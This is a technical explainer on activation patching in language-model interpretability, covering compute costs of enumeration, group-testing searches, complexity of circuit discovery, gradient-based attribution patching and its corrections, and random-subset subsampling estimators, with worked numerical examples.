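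With sparse features, the researcher can skip every feature that is inactive on both prompts, because replacing zero with zero has no effect. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this leaves 20 to 50 times fewer components than there are neurons. The reduction is smaller if the clean and corrupted prompts activate different features, since a feature that is active on either prompt must still be tested. Kramár and colleagues caution that nobody knows how sparse a dictionary can be while accurately reproducing the activations of the largest models. Even so, Zhang and colleagues identify sparse features as the setting where activation patching takes the most computation.

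Another option is to start with coarse components and examine only the promising ones in detail. Kramár and colleagues tested a method called Blocks, which assigns components to groups at random, patches each group as a whole, and then measures individual components in the groups with the largest effects. With N components in groups of size b, testing every group takes N/b runs, and measuring each component in k of the groups takes another k × b. The total is lowest, at 2√(kN), when b = √(N/k). For the small model's 36,864 neurons, if ten groups are examined in detail, the best group size is about 61 and the search takes about 1,200 runs, about a thirtieth of the number needed to test every neuron individually.

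The other method, Hierarchical, repeatedly splits large groups into smaller ones. If only one of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron positions had any effect, splitting into three at each step would find it in about 60 runs.

Both calculations assume that a group containing an important component has a large effect. If one component in a group raises the metric by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.4, the group can appear to do nothing. The same can happen if a group contains a component whose backup is in a different group. Starting with whole layers and then testing the heads within them carries the same risk. A coarse search therefore loses the main advantage of enumeration, which cannot miss a component with a large effect of its own.

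### When enumeration is feasible

Kramár and colleagues write that full sweeps of the most advanced models take "millions to billions of forward passes", which they consider prohibitive. Whether this holds for a given model depends on the components and the prompt. The next table estimates the compute needed for one prompt pair without any of the savings above. The times assume that a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. GPUs often run below this rate on short prompts, so a real sweep could take several times longer.

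| Components | Runs | Operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla heads, 15 tokens | 5,120 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 27 seconds |
| Chinchilla heads, 1,024 tokens | 5,120 | 7.3 × 10¹⁷ | 31 minutes |
| Pairs of Chinchilla heads, 15 tokens | 13 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 19 hours |
| Chinchilla neurons at each position, 15 tokens | 39 million | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 days |
| Chinchilla neurons at each position, 1,024 tokens | 2.7 billion | 3.8 × 10²³ | 30 years |
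| Small model's neurons at each position, 1,024 tokens | 38 million | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours |

Patching every head or layer is feasible at billion-parameter scale when prompts are short. A model with 64 layers of 64 heads needs 4,096 patched runs per prompt pair, or about 410,000 for 100 pairs. With 32 billion parameters and 15-token prompts, those runs take about 16 minutes of GPU time at the assumed rate. Kramár and colleagues say that patching large components on short prompts poses no performance problem. Researchers do this in practice. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports the effects of patching single layers and pairs of layers in OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers and therefore 496 pairs.

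Measuring the effect of each neuron at each position can be feasible when the prompt is very short. Kramár and colleagues measured exact effects in models with up to 12 billion parameters to check their estimates. One of their prompts gives "Barcelona" as a city and asks for its country, and the corrupted version uses "Beijing" instead. Only four positions come at or after the change, which leaves about 2.9 million neuron positions to patch in Pythia-12B, a model with 36 layers of 20,480 neurons. Even so, finding the true effects took so much computation that they used few sets of prompts, many with only a single pair.

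Measuring every component becomes impractical when the components are fine-grained and the prompts are long or numerous. A large AI company could manage the 30 GPU-years in the table, but they cover only one prompt pair. Averaging over 100 prompt pairs would take 3,000 GPU-years, or about 750 with caching. Measuring pairs of components becomes impractical sooner. Measuring all pairs of Chinchilla's heads on 100 short prompt pairs would take about 80 GPU-days, but measuring all pairs of its neurons at separate positions on one 15-token prompt would take thousands of times as much compute as training the model.

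A model's size is therefore a poor guide to whether enumeration is feasible. Parameter count increases the compute needed for each run, but the number of runs depends on the choice of components and prompts. On a 1,024-token prompt, sweeping the small model's neurons at every position takes about 12 times as much compute as sweeping the heads of Chinchilla, which has 600 times as many parameters. Larger models do tend to have more components, but the number of heads grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. Chinchilla has only about 36 times as many heads as the small model.

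When a sweep would take too much compute, attribution patching uses gradients to approximate the results, and the compute it needs per prompt pair hardly depends on the number of components.

### Searching for sets of components

Testing N components one at a time takes a number of runs proportional to N, so a faster computer or a shorter list can make it practical. Searching for sets of components is harder because there are so many: the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, 481 million sets of five and about 770 trillion sets of ten. An algorithm might avoid trying every set, and computational complexity theory studies whether such an algorithm can exist.

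Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse several versions of this search in multilayer perceptrons, treating every neuron as a component. Three of them use the interventions described earlier:

- Ablation: given an input and a number u, find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output.
- Clamping: find at most u neurons that change the output when all are fixed at a given value.
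- Patching: given an input y and a set of other inputs, find at most k neurons whose activations from y are enough to produce y's output on all the others.

All three problems are NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed set quickly by running the network with the intervention, but no algorithm can find a set in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

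The problem remains hard even when restricted to shallow networks or small sets. An exhaustive search for sets of size k takes about Nᵏ/k! runs, so the exponent of N grows with k. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, every algorithm for the patching problem has this kind of growth, even when the network's depth, number of outputs, and largest weight and bias are all small. They also rule out several forms of approximation. For example, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

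These problems concern one input or a known list of inputs. Finding a set of components that works on every possible input can be harder still. A sufficient circuit reproduces the network's output after all other neurons are removed. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding one that works on every input belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder than NP. They suggest this helps explain why a circuit can match a model on the test prompts and fail on others.

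A more modest goal is achievable. Instead of the smallest set, a researcher can look for any set that produces the behaviour, together with one "breaking point", a neuron whose removal from the set stops it from working. Adolfi and colleagues call such a set quasi-minimal and prove that a computer can find one in polynomial time. For patching, a simple binary search is enough:

1. Put the neurons in any order. Patching none of them fails to produce the target output, and patching all of them succeeds.
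2. Patch the first half of the list. If this succeeds, look for the change from failure to success in the first half; otherwise look in the second half.
3. Keep halving until two neighbouring points remain, where patching one more neuron turns failure into success. That neuron is the breaking point.

For a list of 2.7 billion components, this takes about 32 steps. The result is much weaker than a minimal circuit, because the other neurons in the set may be unnecessary and a different order can give a different breaking point. A widely used circuit-finding algorithm tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this algorithm is well suited to finding such sets, which would explain why it often returns circuits with unnecessary parts.

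Checking a short list of components for redundancy is also feasible. Deciding whether any combination of components on the list would break the behaviour is hard in general, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially only with the length of the list. A list of 20 components has about a million subsets, which can be tested in a manageable number of short runs.

The hardness results show that no efficient method works for every network, but trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but read the mixed record of existing circuit-finding methods as evidence against it. They also point out that NP-complete problems can be translated into the satisfiability problem, which fast solvers can often solve in practice. Their proofs cover multilayer perceptrons, which transformers contain, so the results apply most directly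 to searches for sets of neurons. The results do not imply that measuring single components is hard.

Finding a minimal circuit is difficult, so Sun redefines what a circuit is. Sun assigns each connection a number, the average change in the metric when that connection alone is ablated, instead of labelling it as in or out. This replaces a search over subsets with a list of separate effects, one for each of Gemma-2-2B's 79,000 connections. The problem becomes tractable, but the list leaves out interactions between connections.

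## Gradient estimates of all effects at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate patched runs for all components with a single backward pass. It predicts each component's effect from the slope of the metric, so it is exact only if the metric changes linearly as the activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value. It is the baseline for any estimate based on random sampling, in both compute and accuracy.

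### The first-order estimate

Take the clean run and let only the activation of component n vary. The metric is then a function L(a) of that activation. Its value at n(x) is the clean metric, and its value at n(x′) is the metric of the patched run. A first-order Taylor expansion predicts the second value from the first:

L(a + δ) ≈ L(a) + g · δ

Here δ = n(x′) − n(x) is the change in the activation, and g is the gradient, which lists the derivative of the metric with respect to each number in the activation on the clean run. Subtracting L(a) from both sides gives the estimated effect:

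Î(n; x, x′) = g · δ

Suppose head A from the earlier example outputs two numbers, (2.0, −1.0) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.0) on the corrupted one. The output changes by (−1.5, 2.0). If the gradient is (0.8, −0.2), the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.8 + 2.0 × (−0.2) = −1.6. The exact effect was −1.8.

For all components together, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, saving the activations.
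2. Do a backward pass from the metric of the clean run, saving the gradient at every component.
3. For each component, multiply the change in activation by the gradient and add up the products.

The third step takes almost no compute, and a backward pass takes about as much as two runs, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four runs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example of patching every head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt. That would take 120,000 patched runs, or about 30,000 times as much compute as the gradient estimate. For the sweep of Chinchilla's neurons on a 1,024-token prompt, the factor is about 670 million.

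Nanda describes the denoising version, which takes the gradient on the corrupted run instead. Kramár and colleagues use the noising version above and point out that researchers had already used similar formulas to prune networks. Across many prompt pairs, they average the absolute values of the estimates, so a component whose estimated effect changes sign between pairs keeps a high rank even if its average effect I(n) is small.

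Attribution patching estimates add up within a layer. The estimate for a whole MLP layer is the sum of the estimates for its neurons, and the estimate for a head at all positions is the sum of its estimates at each position. This is convenient, but it means attribution patching cannot detect interactions between components in the same layer.

### Where a straight line is good enough

On the name task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the approximation was good for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in several models. These are the medians for Pythia-410M:

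| Component | Median relative error |
|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4.1% |
| MLP neuron, after the nonlinear function | 4.3% |
| MLP neuron, before the nonlinear function | 35.2% |
| Residual stream at one layer | 45.4% |

Gradient estimates for the residual stream are poor partly because normalisation rescales the whole vector before each layer uses it. In a simplified case, normalisation divides a two-number vector by its length, and the metric is the first number of the result. If the clean vector is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (0, 1), the metric falls from 1 to 0. But at (1, 0), a small change in either number leaves the metric unchanged to first order, so the gradient and the estimated change are both zero. If the backward pass treats the length as a constant, as Nanda recommends, the gradient becomes (1, 0) and the estimate is the correct −1. The problem is smaller for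 a single head, because replacing its output usually changes the stream's length and direction much less than replacing the whole stream does.

Nanda's explanation for the first MLP layer is that GPT-2 small uses it to extend the vectors that represent tokens. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so a value halfway between two of them may not mean anything to later layers.

### Saturated attention

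Overestimates are easier to catch than large underestimates. If an estimate is too high, one run is enough to reveal the mistake during verification, which measures the exact effects of the highest-ranked components. If the estimate is far too low, the component is a false negative and never gets verified. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for the causes of false negatives and found two.

One cause is saturation. The softmax in an attention head is nearly flat when one position has almost all the weight. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first position's score minus the second's. Each unit of weight on the first position adds 3 to the metric. On the clean prompt, d is 6 and the weight is 0.9975. With the query from the corrupted prompt, d is −2 and the weight is 0.1192.

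- Exact effect: 3 × (0.1192 − 0.9975) = −2.63
- Gradient estimate: the slope at d = 6 is 3 × 0.9975 × 0.0025 = 0.0074, and 0.0074 × (−8) = −0.06

The estimate is about 45 times too small because it uses the slope on the flat part of the curve, which doesn't reflect the drop further along. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys that had large exact effects but ranked low by estimated effect. Patching many of these caused large changes in attention weights.

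Their repair is to recompute the softmax and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For a query, the estimate becomes

Î(query) = (attention weights with the corrupted query − clean attention weights) · (gradient with respect to the attention weights)

In the example this is −0.8783 × 3 = −2.63, which is exact because everything after the softmax is linear.

Keys take more work because each key affects the weights at its own position and every later one. Recomputing all the weights separately for each key would take a number of operations proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key changes only one score in each softmax, so the new weight on that key's position can be computed from the old weight and the change in score, and the other weights all grow or shrink by the same factor. With this shortcut, the number of operations is proportional to the square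 of the prompt's length. The repair for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two runs.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. If the two effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in one of them can reduce the estimated total effect to nearly zero.

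Suppose a component has a direct effect of −2.00 and an indirect effect of +1.80, for a total of −0.20. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but 10% too large for the indirect effect, at +1.98, the estimated total is −0.02, a tenth of the true value.

The repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, which removes every path through the layer from the estimate. GradDrop then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

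If the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them, dropping that layer gives an estimate of −2.00. Excluding the component's own layer, dropping any of the other 22 gives −0.02. The mean absolute estimate is therefore (2.00 + 22 × 0.02)/23 = 0.11. This is about half the true size but five times the original estimate, which may be enough to get the component selected for verification. In a deeper model, the one informative estimate would count for less in the mean.

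To check whether cancellation explained the worst false negatives among Pythia-12B's neurons, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 is a sign of cancellation. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Of the three neurons whose estimates GradDrop improved most, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, it must have been between indirect paths.

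The two repairs together are called AtP*. GradDrop adds computation because it needs one backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results can save nearly half of that work. Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs reduces GradDrop's benefit. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both repairs for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They found that these gradient methods beat the sampling methods they tried, and they used random subsets to bound the size of any remaining false negatives.

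### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang take a more general approach, which is to add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

L(a + δ) − L(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. It describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The full matrix would be very large, but the correction uses only the product Hδ. To compute this product, the researcher takes the gradient g, forms the dot product g · δ, and differentiates it with a second backward pass.

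The size of the correction relative to the original estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

If R is small, the curve is nearly straight at the starting point. If R is around 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. When the remainder is small, R is close to the relative error of the uncorrected estimate.

A parabola fitted at the starting point can still be wrong far away from it. The multi-step form divides the change δ into K equal steps, recomputes g and H at the start of each one, and adds up the results. For a sufficiently smooth function, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². The saturated attention example shows the difference:

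| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.06 |
| One second-order step | −0.29 |
| Five second-order steps | −2.76 |
| Exact effect | −2.63 |

With one step, the estimate is nine times too small, but the score R is about 4, so the problem is detectable. The error falls to about 5% with five steps.

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads, using the log probability of the correct next token as the metric. They report the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

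| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name task | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name task | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

In Pythia-410M, the error more than doubled after one correction step. Zhang and Wang argue that the correction overshoots because swapping the names changes the activations too much for a parabola fitted at the starting point to stay accurate. Five steps brought the error only slightly below that of the uncorrected estimate.

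In theory, the estimate should converge to the exact effect with enough steps, but the error levels off at about 18% on Pythia-410M and stays above 30% on factual recall in every model tested. More steps do not seem to remove this error, so it probably comes from something other than the curvature that the method corrects.

The correction can matter for individual components. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names has an exact effect of 0.765 on the name task, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimates this effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. One second-order step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The score for this head is (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest.

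Across 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of those with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. Zhang and Wang propose using the score to decide which components to correct. This saves little computation for the one-step version, because computing the score already requires the correction term. It makes more sense to use the score to choose components for the multi-step version or for exact measurement.

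The cost of the correction also depends on whether components can share the computation. Zhang and Wang describe computing one product for all components together, and report 2.2 seconds per prompt for Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. But component i's share of a joint product is

δᵢ · (Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + … + HᵢNδN)

This includes component i's interactions with the other components, while the effect of patching component i alone depends only on the term with Hᵢᵢ. Computing a separate product for each component avoids this problem, but the amount of computation then grows with the number of components again. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head per prompt for five steps. An exact measurement takes only one forward pass per head, so correcting heads separately takes more computation than measuring them.

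### Nearby or downstream nonlinearity

The two papers disagree about where the errors come from. Kramár and colleagues trace many important false negatives to the nonlinear function immediately after the component, such as the softmax that follows a query. Zhang and Wang conclude that the main source of error is the response of the whole downstream network, so correcting for nearby nonlinearities is not enough. Their main evidence comes from MLP neurons, measured before the nonlinear function f. In three model families, the curvature of the metric was 2 to 66 times the curvature of f, and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the curvature of f alone produced errors above 750%.

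This comparison is weaker than it looks. If z is the neuron's input and f(z) its output, the chain rule gives

d²L/dz² = L′ × f″(z) + L″ × f′(z)²

where L′ and L″ are the first and second derivatives of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The first term is the contribution of the nearby nonlinearity and the second is that of the downstream network. Zhang and Wang compared the left-hand side with f″(z) alone, leaving out L′, which varies from neuron to neuron. The two could therefore differ greatly in size and correlate poorly even if the downstream term were zero.

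Zhang and Wang's error figures are a better test of where the error comes from. The exact effect of replacing a neuron's value is the same just before f as just after it, but only the estimate made before f has to approximate f. The median error was 35.2% before f and 4.3% after it in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% before and 6.2% after in Pythia-2.8B. If the downstream network caused most of the error, replacing the value after f would have made little difference, so most of the error for neurons measured before f comes from f itself. Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by measuring neurons after f.

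For attention heads, however, Zhang and Wang measured the outputs, which come after the softmax, so any error they found there had to arise downstream. They did not test queries and keys, where Kramár and colleagues found saturation. Kramár and colleagues' second cause of error, cancellation, also involves later layers. The findings are therefore mostly compatible, and the main source of error depends on which component the researcher patches.

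Zhang and Wang also compared their correction with AtP* on attention heads in Pythia-410M and reported errors of 1.0% for their correction and 2.9% for AtP*. However, this is weak evidence about the original AtP*, because they wrote their own version and their description of both repairs differs from the original. For example, they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, instead of dropping one layer at a time.

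### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path between the clean and corrupted activations instead of using the slope at one end. For a single component on a smooth path, the estimate converges to the exact effect as the slope is measured at more points. In the saturated attention example, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of five equal segments gives −2.66, and the exact effect is −2.63. But doing this separately for every component takes more computation than measuring the effects exactly.

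EAP-IG, a version that needs less computation, applies the idea to edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of connections. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes EAP as multiplying the change in the sending component's activation by the gradient at the receiving component's input. One form of EAP-IG moves all the activations together from their clean values to their corrupted ones, with one forward and one backward pass at each point, so the number of passes no longer depends on the number of components. But, as Zhang and Wang point out, the scores don't estimate each connection's separate effect, because moving everything together mixes interactions into them.

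### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats some quantities as constants, including the divisor in normalisation and the attention weights. A common activation function in MLPs multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. RelP treats that factor as a constant too, which replaces the local slope with the ratio of output to input. RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching and can also be used in either direction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies it to denoising by computing the coefficients on the corrupted prompt.

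*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared its method with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs from the name task in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains were also large for the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement, the circuits of sparse features found with RelP were about as good as those found with ten-step integrated gradients.

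These are large improvements for no extra compute, but RelP needs suitable rules for each model architecture. Treating attention weights as constants also removes every path from a query or key to the output. RelP would then estimate the effect of every query and key as zero, making the false negatives from saturation worse.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), from Edin and colleagues, aims to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together. In their example, a head has attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If either of the first two scores is removed, the softmax moves its weight to the other and the output stays at 1. Removing both lowers the output to 0. The gradient for each score is zero, which is correct for removing one score but misses the effect of removing both.

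GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly, so that positions with different values also count.
- It treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant.
- It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

Halving is used because the ordinary gradient can count an input twice. If a query is 4X and a key is 5X, their product is 20X². At X = 3 the product is 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360. Halving gives the right answer here, and so does a second-order correction, since the product is quadratic in X. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too crude when a component affects the query and key by different amounts.

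GIM's performance depends on the goal. Edin and colleagues tested it on a benchmark that scores circuits of different sizes by how much of the model's performance they preserve. Averaged over eleven combinations of model and task, EAP scored 0.93, the better version of EAP-IG 1.56 and GIM 2.13. On a second measure, which ignores the sign of the estimates, GIM and EAP-IG scored about the same. When Zhang and Wang compared GIM's estimates with the exact effects of single heads, GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This is unsurprising because GIM is designed to estimate joint effects, but it makes GIM a poor substitute for measuring I(n).

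### A model where the estimates fail

Most of these tests used language models, and good results on one model may not carry over to another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They corrupted the instruction, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, changing "left" to "right", or deleting the whole instruction. They then patched the attention output of whole layers in the part of each model that generates movements, using the error in the predicted movements as the metric.

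| Model | Pearson correlation with exact effects | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Neither correlation for π0.5 is statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.45). Attribution patching's worst failures involved changes of direction. In several layers, it gave effects close to zero or slightly positive where the exact effects were strongly negative. Leaving them out raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but barely changed the Pearson correlation, which was 0.097.

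Wulff and Cangelosi patched whole layers, and Kramár and colleagues had warned that the approximation might be worse for such large components. Component size cannot fully explain the poor estimates, however, because the approximation worked well for the same kind of patch in GR00T N1.7. The two models differ in several ways, including how the instruction reaches the part that generates movements, and the study does not establish which difference matters. Researchers therefore need some exact measurements from an unfamiliar model to know whether to trust gradient estimates for it.

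## Estimates from random subsets of components

A researcher can patch a random subset of components in each run. Each run is a real intervention and gives some information about every component, including those left out of the subset. Enumeration also runs the patched model, but each run gives information about only one component. Attribution patching never runs the patched model, so its estimates can be badly wrong, as they were for π0.5.

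### The subsampling estimator

Kramár and colleagues call this method subsampling. The researcher chooses a probability p and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a prompt pair.
2. Put each component into a subset with probability p, independently of the others.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt with every component in the subset set to its corrupted activation, and record the change in the metric.
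4. Repeat until there are m patched runs.
5. For each component n, take the mean change over the runs that patched n and subtract the mean change over the runs that did not.

The estimate is therefore

Î(n) = (mean change with n in the subset) − (mean change with n left out)

The other components are equally likely to be patched in both groups of runs, so their contributions cancel on average, leaving the effect of n. This relies on the additivity assumption, that the effect of patching a set of components is the sum of their separate effects.

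Suppose the effects of heads A, B and C from the first example, −1.8, −0.1 and +0.4, add up exactly. With p = 0.5, four runs might look like this:

| Subset patched | Change in the metric |
|---|---|
| A and B | −1.9 |
| A | −1.8 |
| B and C | +0.3 |
| C | +0.4 |

Each estimate uses all four runs. For A, the estimate is −1.85 − 0.35 = −2.2. For B, it is −0.8 − (−0.7) = −0.1, which is exactly right. For C, it is 0.35 − (−1.85) = +2.2, more than five times the true effect. By chance, every run that patched C left A unpatched, so the estimate for C includes the absence of A's harmful effect. With more runs, the two heads would be patched together about as often as separately, and the error would shrink.

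The method takes m + 2 runs on a single prompt pair, or 3m runs if every patched run uses a new pair, because each pair needs its own clean and corrupted runs. Memory use does not grow with m, because the method stores only a count, a sum and a sum of squares for each component and each group of runs.

### How many runs it takes

The error is easy to derive for one prompt pair with additive effects. Let S be the sum of the squared effects of all components other than n. Whether a given component is in the subset is a random variable with variance p(1 − p), so the change in the metric varies between runs in the same group with variance p(1 − p)S. About mp runs include n and about m(1 − p) leave it out. The variance of the difference between the two means is therefore

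p(1 − p)S × [1/(mp) + 1/(m(1 − p))] = S/m

and the standard error is √(S/m). The probability p cancels out. Moving p closer to one half makes each run noisier, but it also divides the runs more evenly between the two groups.

Suppose ten components have effects of size 1 and a million have effects of size 0.001, with mixed signs. Then

S = 10 × 1² + 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 11

For one of the ten large components, S is 10 because S excludes that component's own effect, but the difference is small. The next table gives the number of runs needed for an effect to equal five standard errors.

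| Size of effect | Standard error needed | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 27,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 2.75 million |

The threshold is five standard errors because any of the million estimates could be a false alarm. If the errors are normally distributed, noise alone pushes about 2,700 estimates beyond three standard errors, but on average fewer than one beyond five.

Enumeration would take about a million runs. Subsampling takes far fewer for effects of size 1, but more for effects of size 0.01. In general, it takes 25S divided by the square of the effect. This is less than N only if the effect is more than five times the root mean square of all the effects, or about 0.017 here. Subsampling therefore suits behaviours that depend mostly on a few components. If a behaviour depends equally on thousands of them, no component has a large enough effect for subsampling to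 take fewer runs than enumeration.

Most of S comes from the ten large effects, which are also the easiest to find. Once a researcher has found and verified these effects, leaving their components unpatched in all later runs reduces S from 11 to 1. Finding an effect of 0.1 then takes 2,500 runs instead of 27,500, and finding an effect of 0.01 takes 250,000. Kramár and colleagues similarly look for false negatives by setting aside the components ranked highest by gradients and sampling subsets of the rest.

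The formula also requires each component to appear in many subsets. With p = 0.01 and 275 runs, a component appears in fewer than three subsets on average, and about 6% of components appear in none and get no estimate. A larger p would fix this but make interactions more of a problem.

Even 275 runs take about 70 times as much compute as attribution patching needs for a single prompt pair. The extra compute can be worthwhile because subsampling does not depend on a gradient. In the saturated attention example, each patched run would recompute the softmax, so if effects add up, the subsampling estimate would converge to the exact effect.

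### What interactions do to the estimate

Effects in a real model do not simply add up. Kramár and colleagues analyse the simplest departure from additivity, in which each pair of components has its own interaction σ:

effect of a subset = sum of the separate effects + sum of σ(n, n′) over the pairs in the subset

When n is in the subset, each other component n′ is there too with probability p, and then the pair contributes σ(n, n′). All terms that do not involve n have the same average in both groups of runs and cancel. The expected estimate is therefore

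I(n) + p × (sum of n's interactions with all other components)

The second term is a bias, so adding more runs doesn't reduce it. Suppose a component has no effect of its own but an interaction of 0.0001 with each of a million others. These interactions sum to 100, so at p = 0.01 the bias is 1, and the component looks as important as the ten that matter. Reducing p to 0.001 cuts the bias to 0.1, but each component then appears in a tenth as many subsets.

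This is an extreme case. The sum of a component's interactions is how much its effect would change if all the other components were patched too, and few metrics can change by 100. For head A in the first example, the gap between noising and denoising was 0.6, so the bias at p = 0.01 would be 0.006. Interactions with mixed signs also tend to cancel. If the million interactions of 0.0001 had random signs, their sum would typically be about 0.1 and the bias about 0.001.

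Comparing a component's effects in clean and corrupted runs is a useful check, but it can miss a large bias if the pairwise model is wrong. Suppose a behaviour needs 100 components, and patching any one of them lowers the metric by 3, but patching more has no further effect. Each component has an effect of −3 in a clean run and 0 in a corrupted one, so the predicted bias at p = 0.01 is 0.03. But patching a component changes the metric only if none of the other 99 is in the subset, which happens in 37% of runs. The expected estimate is therefore −1.1, a bias of 1.9. At p = 0.03, the expected estimate is only −0.15.

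Interactions also add noise. If every pair among the million components had an interaction of 0.0001 with a random sign, the variance at p = 0.01 would rise from 11/m to about 61/m, so the researcher would need more than five times as many runs for the same precision. Most of this extra variance is proportional to p.

Kramár and colleagues chose p from two values, 0.01 and 0.03, after larger ones consistently gave worse results in early tests. Interactions between components are probably the reason, because if effects were additive, p would not affect the error once there were enough runs. The Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B has about 2.9 million neuron positions to patch, so even p = 0.01 means patching about 29,000 of them at once.

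The bias arises because subsampling measures a slightly different quantity from I(n). It estimates the average effect of patching n when a random fraction p of the other components are also patched. Some researchers want an average of this kind, such as a Shapley value. If the goal is to measure the effect of n alone, p should be as small as the number of runs allows.

### Testing components in groups

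The Blocks and Hierarchical searches described earlier are forms of group testing. Laboratories use the same idea when they pool blood samples from many people and test individuals only if the pool is positive. Like subsampling, these searches assume that effects roughly add up, but the researcher divides the components into groups only once, so each component is always grouped with the same others.

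For Blocks, Kramár and colleagues tried group sizes from 2 to 250. In the example with a million components, testing groups of 250 would take 4,000 runs, and measuring every component in the ten most promising groups would take another 2,500. The small effects add only about 0.016 to a typical group (0.001 × √250), so a group containing one component with a large effect stands out.

Two components with large, opposite effects can still cancel out if they share a group. Blocks measures the groups with the largest effects first, so it would leave that group until near the end. If five of the ten large effects are positive and five are negative, 25 pairs could cancel out. With 4,000 groups, the chance that at least one of these pairs shares a group is about 0.6%.

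Larger groups are much more likely to contain large effects of both signs. Hierarchical search starts with large groups and always splits the one with the largest effect. If each split makes B parts, finding a single important component among N takes about B × log(N)/log(B) runs. This is lowest when B is about 2.7, which is why Kramár and colleagues chose three. In their deepest version, the first groups hold up to 531,441 components, so a million components would form two groups, and large effects of both signs would almost certainly share one.

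The search postpones splitting a group with a small total but does not discard it. In the version Kramár and colleagues used, a subgroup also never gets a higher priority than the group it came from. They added this rule to make the search less sensitive to how many groups the computer tests at once. The drawback is that a component whose effect was cancelled by another's stays low in the queue even after a split separates the two.

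Subsampling draws a new random subset of components for each run, so the same components are not always patched together. Two components with opposite effects can mask each other only in the runs that patch both. At p = 0.01, that is about one in a hundred of the runs that patch a given one of them.

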